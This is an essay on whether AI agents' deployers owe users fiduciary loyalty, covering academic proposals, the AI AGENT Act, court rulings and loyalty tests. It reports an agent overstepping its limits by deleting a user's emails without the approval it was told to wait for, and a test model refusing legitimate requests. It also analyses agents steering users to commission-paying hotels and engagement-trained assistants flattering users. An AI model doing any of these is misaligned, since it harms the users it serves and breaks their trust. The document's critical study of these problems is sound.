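AI agents also act with delegated authority. As Genasci Smith and colleagues describe it, the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the actions, sometimes using her passwords and stored payment details. In April 2025 Amazon introduced "Buy for Me", an AI agent that buys products from other companies' websites while the shopper stays in Amazon's app. Amazon also sells its own goods and advertising, and it does not tell shoppers how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives. A shopper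 who delegates a purchase may never see the options the agent passed over, whereas the driver whose map sent her past a pancake restaurant could at least look at the road and turn off.

### Marks's test for an AI fiduciary

In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* (2026), William Marks gives the fullest answer to the question that Ayres and Balkin left open. He begins by arguing that the original proposal failed because it applied a sound idea to digital platforms, which lack three things that fiduciary law has always required.

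A social network has no defined purpose to serve for each member, as a doctor does in treating illness or a trustee in managing a fund. Meaningful delegation is also missing, because someone who posts photographs on Facebook has not asked it to decide or do anything important on her behalf. Platforms also lack vulnerability based on trust, since a company may know a great deal about a person who has never relied on its judgement.

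Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists, agents and companions, and Marks argues that these systems cultivate the features that platforms lacked. He does not conclude that every chatbot makes its provider a fiduciary. Users may reasonably expect less of a "doctor bot" than of a doctor. A court would have to look at how the company marketed and designed the system, how the system presents itself in conversation, and how users rely on it. Cases would range from an app sold as a therapist to a system that users credit with an authority it never claimed.

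Marks thinks that AI, unlike older technology, can help to create the duty through its own words. A company might advertise its chatbot modestly and still become a fiduciary if the chatbot tells a grieving man that it understands him better than his family does and that he should follow its advice.

The duty would fall on the deployer, the company that offers the system to users, because it put the system in front of a vulnerable person. Marks limits the duty to loyalty, care and confidentiality within the scope of what the system undertook to do. The deployer does not become the user's doctor or lawyer, or owe everything they would owe. The duty arises from that particular deployment, not from the company's dealings with its users in general. The deployer could not disclaim the duty with standard wording in its terms of service. Marks argues that letting a company win a fiduciary's trust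 while disclaiming a fiduciary's responsibility would permit the opportunism that fiduciary law exists to prevent.

Basing the duty on what the system undertook to do is better than comparing Facebook to a doctor, and it fits specialised products well. It fits general assistants less well because they have no defined purpose until someone asks them for something. A user may ask for a recipe and then, in the same conversation, ask about chest pain. The duty could begin partway through, and the deployer would have to build the system without knowing which conversations would give rise to the duty.

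Marks rules out boilerplate disclaimers, but his test depends partly on how the system presents itself, so a chatbot that regularly told users it was not their adviser would presumably give its deployer a better defence. Some people would still rely on it. Two of Marks's factors would then conflict, and it is hard to predict which a court would favour.

### Where agency law fits and where it does not

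Agency law seems at first to offer an easier route, because legal agents are always fiduciaries. A legal agent is a person who has agreed to act for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) uses agency law and the economics of delegation to identify which old problems AI agents revive and which old remedies would still work.

The problems that arise with human agents also arise with AI agents. Kolt's example is a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to turn the money into $1 million within months by selling online. The user does not specify which platform to use, what to sell or which sales tactics are acceptable. A human agent given this instruction would have to infer what the principal reasonably wanted, and sometimes ask. The duty of loyalty would bar the human agent from exploiting the gaps, so the principal would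 not have to list every forbidden act. A human agent must also tell the principal about important facts, and normally may not delegate the work without consent. Users of AI agents need similar protection, since they often cannot judge the software beforehand, check its work afterwards or detect a conflict of interest.

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an authoritative summary of the American rules, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", so a program cannot be a legal agent. The *Restatement* limits this to "at present", and Kolt cites several scholars who would let sufficiently autonomous systems qualify. But he also quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, who warned that treating AI systems as legal agents would help least where people most needed it. A principal is generally not liable for what a legal agent does beyond its authority. If an AI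 agent went far beyond its instructions, the law would therefore presume that the AI agent was responsible, even though it could not pay.

The usual remedies are also designed for people. A company can tie an executive's pay to results, and a court can impose a fine or end a career. Software does not respond to money unless someone programs it to, and the philosopher Matthew Oliver observed that doing so would create the conflict of interest that agency law is meant to prevent. Many failures of AI agents also have nothing to do with motive. In February 2026 a security researcher at Meta reported that her AI agent had deleted emails from her inbox, although she had told it only to recommend deletions and wait for her approval. Nobody profited from the deletions, which look like a failure of care that a duty of loyalty would not have covered.

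All of this is a strong argument against making the AI agent itself the fiduciary, but a much weaker one against imposing the duty on the company, which responds to fines and can change the software. Kolt notes that private, for-profit corporations are developing the most advanced AI agents, and that these systems do not by default show the "single-minded loyalty" to users that the law expects of a legal agent.

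### Several parties behind one assistant

Even if the duty falls on a company, several companies may be behind an assistant. Inyoung Cheong and colleagues object that no single party's loyalty is at issue, because a model's trainers, hosts, tool suppliers and users all shape what it does.

In a hypothetical case, three companies provide parts of a travel assistant. One trained the underlying model, another built the assistant and offers it to the public, and a third supplies the hotel search, which lists hotels that pay commission first. The assistant books a room for $240 when a better one was available for $190. The company that offers the assistant received none of the commission and may not have known about it, and the search company never dealt with the traveller.

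Ayres and Balkin had considered a similar chain when they discussed defamation by chatbots. They compared the companies to the makers of a product's parts, each with a duty that depends on its role. That works for a duty of care, because each company can be more or less careful. A duty of loyalty is harder to divide, since it depends on whom a company has agreed to serve. Agency law offers some help, because it makes an agent who appoints a subagent responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. By analogy, the company that offers the travel assistant would be responsible for the hotel search it chose to connect, and would have a reason to find out who was paying for the rankings. Balkin's later demand that duties "run with the data" follows much the same logic.

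The analogy is incomplete because the deployer may have no way to discover that the model's developer has trained it to favour the developer's own products. Marks's theory does not easily extend to the developer, because the user trusted an assistant and may never have heard of the company that trained the model. Genasci Smith and colleagues would cover this case by binding both developers and deployers. The distinction does not matter when the two are the same company, as with OpenAI and ChatGPT.

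The objection by Cheong and colleagues is strongest for open-source software. The AI agent that deleted the researcher's emails was OpenClaw, a free program that people can install and run themselves. A user who does this, chooses the model and adds the tools is nearly her own deployer, and it is hard to name anyone who has undertaken to be loyal to her. For the commercial services that most people use, the objection mainly shows that more than one company may owe the user some duty.

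### Courts or Congress

Marks believes that courts can start now and that "no legislation is needed to begin", while Genasci Smith and colleagues think the duty will require action by Congress or regulators. They disagree less than it appears because they are discussing different parts of the law.

The Stanford brief argues that an AI agent cannot be a legal agent, because the law treats software as an instrument. The companies behind it are unlikely to count as the user's legal agents either, because a principal must directly control a legal agent's actions, and a user does not control OpenAI or Amazon in this way. Agency law can therefore guide the design of the duty but cannot impose it. Genasci Smith and colleagues want a statute modelled on the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. The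 duty would apply only while an AI agent was acting for a user with delegated authority, and would begin with sectors such as healthcare and finance.

The Stanford brief may be right about agency, but Marks's argument does not depend on agency, because courts also find fiduciary relationships on the facts, when one party has placed trust in another and become vulnerable by doing so. Solove quotes a New York court that in 1972 defined such a relationship by the trust one person places in another's "integrity and fidelity". That definition does not mention control. The eToys claim against Goldman Sachs was of this kind and rested on the bank's role as an adviser. A user could make the same kind of claim against the deployer of an AI adviser without showing that she controlled anyone.

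Recognizing the duty through the courts would also help defend it against a First Amendment challenge, because a judge who found a fiduciary relationship on the evidence would have established the resemblance to traditional fiduciaries that Balkin's constitutional argument depends on.

Legislation still has practical advantages. It could cover developers who have no direct relationship with users and specify in advance which services carry the duty. Courts would decide one case at a time, years after the event, and only if a user had noticed the betrayal and thought it worth suing over. But waiting for Congress would also mean delay. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which would forbid AI agents from benefiting their providers to the user's detriment, was still a discussion draft in August 2026.

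No American court appears to have ruled on a user's claim that an AI company breached a fiduciary duty to her. Judges had years to recognise older platforms as information fiduciaries and did not. Marks can explain this by the features that those platforms lacked, but his explanation remains untested until somebody brings the claim. Users who sue tend to rely on other law. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* describes claims of misrepresentation, breach of contract and violations of consumer protection statutes. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI does concern an alleged breach of trust, but toward donors, not users. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, the judge left a jury to decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI commit that breach.

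Two rulings from 2026 come closer to the question. In *United States v. Heppner*, a criminal case in New York, Judge Jed Rakoff held in February that attorney-client privilege did not protect documents that the defendant created with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and then sent to his lawyer. He reasoned that privilege requires a trusting human relationship with a licensed professional who owes fiduciary duties. The law firm Procopio, in *Lessons from US v Heppner*, interprets the decision as holding that no such relationship could exist between a user and an AI platform. Lawfare puts more weight on Claude's express disclaimer that it does not give legal advice or owe any fiduciary obligation.

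A company facing a claim like Marks's would certainly cite *Heppner*, and the weight the court gave to the disclaimer should worry Marks. But the court decided what prosecutors may read, not what Anthropic owes its users. Privilege requires a lawyer, whereas a fiduciary need not be a licensed professional and can be a company, such as Goldman Sachs.

The other ruling concerned Perplexity, whose browser includes an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and won a preliminary injunction. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the injunction on 4 August 2026, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini reports in *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's site with the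 assistant's help. ZwillGen, another law firm, quotes the court's description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

Deployers may try to build on this, because if the user is the one who acts, the company looks more like a toolmaker, and toolmakers do not ordinarily owe their customers loyalty. But unlike an ordinary tool, an AI assistant can recommend products, and the company can change how it works after release. The court was also interpreting a statute about access to computers, and it noted that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on how to allocate responsibility for AI agents.

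## What loyalty would require of an AI agent and how it could be enforced

Even if a company owes its users loyalty, it may be unclear which conduct would breach that duty. A hypothetical example makes the proposals easier to compare. A traveller asks an AI agent to book her a good hotel room for under $200. It books one for $180, and the hotel pays the deployer a $20 commission. A nearby room with better reviews was available for $150. The traveller never learns about the commission or the cheaper room.

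### The Stanford brief's four obligations

Genasci Smith and colleagues would require developers and deployers to disclose any commercial relationship that could influence an AI agent's decisions, such as a referral fee. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already expects this of paid endorsers, and a legal agent must tell the principal about important facts. The deployer would therefore have to tell the traveller about the $20. That notice would not include the fact that a better room cost $150, so it would help only if she received it before the booking and had time to look for another room herself.

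A rule against steering would govern the choice itself, by requiring companies to ensure that their AI agents do not direct users to the company's own products or partners in ways that "materially undermine the user's interests". The hotel booking looks like a clear breach, since the traveller paid a fifth more for a worse room. But the rule is more lenient than the one for trustees. A trustee who took a secret commission would be in breach even if the hotel was the best in town, whereas a breach of this rule depends on how the booking compares with the alternatives. If the other room had cost $178, the deployer could call the difference immaterial, and it could say the same about every booking it made.

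Companies could use data from the AI agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to another use. The deployer could not tell a hotel chain that a traveller had been willing to pay $200, or train a model on data from her trip, without her consent. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare such uses to a lawyer trading shares on a client's information, which is a breach even if the client loses nothing. The consent exception is the weak point of this rule, as it was for social networks.

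Finally, a company would need the user's approval before its AI agent took certain high-stakes actions or acted in sensitive areas such as financial services. Booking a $180 hotel room would probably not require approval. Even if it did, the traveller might approve the booking because she had not seen the alternative.

All four obligations apply only within the delegated task, as in the pension law the brief uses as its model. The deployer would be a fiduciary when its AI agent chose the hotel and an ordinary business when it set its subscription price. This limit makes the proposal easier to accept, but it leaves a gap when an AI only gives advice. If the traveller had asked a chatbot to recommend a hotel and then booked the room herself, the commission could have influenced the advice in the same way, but the obligations would not have applied because she had delegated nothing.

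The law would begin with healthcare and finance, so it would not cover hotels at first. The brief also uses healthcare and finance to answer the objection about shareholders. Companies in those sectors already owe duties to patients and clients, which coexist with their duties to shareholders and sometimes override them. Tuch made much the same point about banks.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a draft of the AI AGENT Act on 29 June 2026. He introduced the bill on 21 July, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports, although the Stanford brief still called it a discussion draft in August. The Senate referred the bill, S. 5051, to its Commerce Committee, and no further action appears to have followed.

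The June text, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), covers "custodial user agents", programs that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on her behalf. A large platform is one with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States, and it would have to give these agents access on fair terms. An agent's provider is any entity that operates or offers it, including a user who runs it for herself. A person who installed OpenClaw on her own computer could therefore be a provider with duties to herself, which seems pointless.

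The bill's duties go further than those in the Stanford brief. An AI agent could not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause her foreseeable harm, or act against her directions or reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep real-time records of its actions that the user could see. It could not pass its authority to another company's system without her specific permission, and that system would then owe her the same duties. The bill would also ban selling her data or using it for advertising or profiling. The user could not waive any of these protections by contract or consent.

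If the traveller's AI agent booked through a large travel site, the $180 room would probably break these rules. The ban on self-dealing is oddly worded, because it refers to a benefit to the AI agent, while the $20 went to the company behind it. But the traveller could reasonably expect an AI agent not to pay more for a worse room, and the extra $30 was foreseeable. She could not have waived that expectation, because the bill overrides any terms of service that conflict with the duties.

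Providers would have to register with the FTC before their AI agents used a platform's interface, and the FTC could let them register by attesting to their own compliance. The FTC or an independent certifier would then review the registration within 180 days. The FTC could remove a provider that broke the rules, or fine it, counting each affected user as a separate violation. Users could complain to the FTC, but the draft does not give them a right to sue.

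Davis Wright Tremaine points out a large gap in the bill. The bill is written as if AI agents will reach a platform through a separate interface built for them, and it does not address agents that operate the user's own browser and appear to the site as the user. Perplexity's shopping assistant, the subject of Amazon's lawsuit, works through the browser. The bill also does not specify who bears the loss when an AI agent makes a purchase that nobody authorised.

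### Conflicts inside the training

A hotel commission is an easy conflict of interest to recognise because somebody pays it. A company can also have a conflict of interest in how it trains its model. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) considers assistants that people use for weeks or months. Their developers often want to keep people engaged, and they control the training that shapes every answer. An assistant trained to hold attention may agree with a user when it should correct her.

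Lange distinguishes the measures a developer might train on by whose interest they track. If the travel company trained its AI agent on whether guests got good value, there would be no conflict of interest. Ratings given straight after booking are a poor guide to value, since a traveller who has not seen the cheaper room may be delighted. Relying on them is mainly a failure of care, but it becomes disloyal if the company knows about the problem and doesn't fix it because doing so would reduce engagement. Training on revenue or on how often people come back is a full conflict of interest.

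Lange holds that such a conflict breaches the duty of loyalty even if nobody is harmed. A trustee who invests the trust's money in her own venture is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because she owed the beneficiary a judgement made in the beneficiary's interest. Likewise, the travel company would be in breach if commissions had influenced the choice, even if the $180 hotel had turned out to be excellent. Lange applies this demanding standard a little unevenly, since he also writes that developers may consider commercial factors as long as they do not trade the user's interests for their own. Nearly every company wants its customers to come back, including one that charges a flat subscription and sells no advertising. If letting that wish influence training were a breach, few commercial assistants could comply.

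A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. If it cannot, it must neutralise the conflict by keeping it from affecting its judgement, and if that is also impossible, it must stop the activity. Erickson is more lenient and would sometimes accept disclosure. The travel company could eliminate its conflict over commissions by refusing them. Lange suggests neutralising a conflict over engagement by separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design the assistant's behaviour, having outsiders review the training, recording the reasons for decisions, and making identifiable people answerable for those decisions.

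Neutralising a conflict works better for a financial adviser than for an AI model, because her commission is separate from her advice. If her firm puts her on a salary, she will still know which fund is better. An AI model, however, may have been trained to increase a measure of engagement, in which case that measure helped to form its judgement. Moving the engagement team to another building does not remove what the model has already learned, and Lange notes that it is hard to separate that influence from the model's judgement with current methods. A filter that blocked overpriced hotels would improve the bookings, but the company would still face the same conflict in its next training decision. Lange concludes that if engineers cannot solve this, the company must stop the conflicted activity.

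### Designing for loyalty

*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) sets out a procedure for companies that want to comply. The designer first identifies the system's setting and whom it serves. For the travel agent, that means deciding whether it serves the traveller or the employer paying for her trip. The designer then works out those people's interests and how to combine them when they differ. These steps must come before anyone can check whether the system is loyal to those interests and whether the designer has taken enough care. Benthall and Shekman warn that following the procedure would not guarantee compliance, since the law is unsettled.

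One proposal, the "loyalty two-step", pairs a general duty of loyalty with specific rules. The general duty forbids any design that conflicts with the user's best interests. In practice, engineers would train the system to maximise a score that stands for those interests. Such scores are always incomplete, and a system that pursues one can do a great deal of damage. Specific rules therefore set firmer limits, for example by requiring disclosure of conflicts of interest or forbidding the collection of unnecessary data.

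Some arithmetic shows why the travel company would need both. Suppose its AI agent scores each hotel by the money it saves the traveller, plus the deployer's commission multiplied by a weight, *w*. Leaving the reviews aside, the cheaper room saves her $30 and the other earns the deployer $20. The AI agent will choose the $180 room only if 20*w* is more than 30, which means a weight above 1.5. With a weight of 1, it correctly books the cheaper room. But if the hotel that pays commission cuts its price to $160, the traveller loses only $10 by staying there, and the same AI agent will book it. Loyalty therefore requires a weight of zero. A specific rule could come close to ensuring this by keeping all commission data away from the part of the system that ranks hotels, unless the model had already learned in training which chains pay.

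Benthall and Shekman analyze engagement under the duty of care rather than, as Lange does, the duty of loyalty. They imagine a social media company that defends an addictive service by arguing that engagement shows what users want. A court could reply that research on addiction had made engagement an unreasonable measure of users' interests, and find the company negligent. Negligence would be harder to prove than Lange's breach of loyalty, because someone would have to show what a prudent company should have known. The duty of care would also be easier to comply with, because a company could want its users to return as long as it had good evidence that returning was good for them.

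### Testing whether an AI agent is loyal

In April 2025, lawyers, engineers and consumer advocates met at Stanford to discuss how to check a company's claim that its AI agent is loyal. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* reports that they were interested in independent audits and simulated purchases. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) presents an open-source test with 47 scenarios, 40 about consumers and seven about businesses.

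Greenwood gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, instructions based on a contract and a file of the user's preferences. The contract listed duties such as loyalty, care and disclosure, and the file named approved sellers and set a $200 limit per purchase. In one scenario, the user wanted a television and the AI agent stood to earn a 3% commission from Samsung and Best Buy. Automatic checks tested for specific behaviours, such as asking the user to confirm a purchase, and a second model assessed whether the whole answer matched what a loyal AI agent should do.

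The model passed all seven business scenarios and 33 of the 40 consumer ones (82.5%). It failed the other seven by refusing legitimate requests. Asked for the market value of a 2018 Honda Civic, it replied that valuations were outside its authority. It also declined to recommend a restaurant because its approved sellers were Apple and Amazon. Greenwood attributes these refusals to a tension between doing the job and staying within one's authority, which heavy warnings about duty seem to make worse. A company afraid of being sued for disloyalty might well produce an AI agent that refuses too much, which would serve its users badly.

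The results provide much less evidence about conflicts of interest, because only three of the 47 scenarios counted towards that score. The model passed all three, including one in which it was supposed to disclose its links to sellers and did not clearly do so. It also passed every check on whether it let the user confirm a purchase, though in several scenarios it had refused the request, so there was no purchase to confirm. Some state laws may let people undo an automated purchase made in error if they had no chance to confirm it. But confirmation would do little for the traveller, because an agent could ask "Shall I book this room for $180?" without mentioning the room for $150.

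Greenwood did not test a working AI agent that could search and pay. He told the model about its duties in advance and wrote any conflict of interest into the scenario. A real deployer's conflict might lie in the model's training or in a list of hotels that puts the highest payers first, so a model could follow every instruction and still book the wrong room. An auditor could check for this by submitting the same request many times and changing only which hotel paid the commission. If the bookings changed with the commission, the AI agent would be disloyal. The auditor would need to include cases where the overcharge was small, because an AI agent with a weight of 1 would pass whenever it was large.

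### Who would catch a breach

The traveller doesn't know she has lost $30, and even if she found out, no lawyer would take the case for that sum. Yet a deployer that did the same to a million travellers would earn $20 million and cost them $30 million. Genasci Smith and colleagues conclude that private lawsuits would not be enough, even if a statute allowed them. If one such booking in a hundred came to light, the deployer would have to pay more than $2,000 for each of those before steering became unprofitable. The AI AGENT Act's fines could reach that level, because each affected user counts separately.

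A regulator would still have to find the breaches. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that the technology is ready, because nobody can yet get a reliable record of why an AI agent did something. An agent that misjudges what a user wants may also look like one favouring its owner. The traveller's agent, for example, might have picked the more expensive hotel because it predicted that she would like the pool.

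It is hard to tell from a single booking whether an AI agent made an honest mistake or steered the user towards a hotel that pays commission, but much easier from a million bookings. Honest mistakes should favour hotels that pay commission about as often as similar hotels that do not, whereas steering would favour the ones that pay. A regulator could detect the difference without knowing how the model made each choice, provided it had a list of the rooms available each time and the deployer's commission accounts. The AI AGENT Act requires records of the actions an AI agent takes, which might show a $180 booking but leave out a $150 room that was also available. Congress could also require companies to record the options and payments.

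Goodman's political objection is harder to answer. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, so the FTC is now less independent. A registration scheme would let the FTC decide which companies' AI agents could use the large platforms. The FTC also has a thin record on hidden conflicts of interest. The 2024 actions against AI companies that Genasci Smith and colleagues cite concerned exaggerated claims about what products could do.

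Companies could also accept the duty by contract, as Greenwood recommends. Suppliers of legal software often agree to act as a law firm's confidential agent, because lawyers could not otherwise use their products safely. But Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found no duty of loyalty in any of them. Under Marks's test, the traveller would have to prove that the deployer was her fiduciary. A contract would remove that requirement, but she would still have to discover the breach.

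Product liability is a different route. Under New Jersey's bill A5607, a person would have to show injury but not disloyalty. In the U.S. Senate, Dick Durbin's *S. 2937* (2025) has separate sections on developers' and deployers' liability for harm to businesses and consumers. Senator Josh Hawley plans a bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

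This route suits accidents. Suppose the AI agent earned no commission but ignored the traveller's note about a severe allergy, and she fell ill in her room. She could sue over the injury, but she would have no claim under a duty of loyalty, because nobody had put another interest ahead of hers. The $180 booking caused no injury, so she would need a duty of loyalty to sue over the $20 that the company she relied on took for sending her there.
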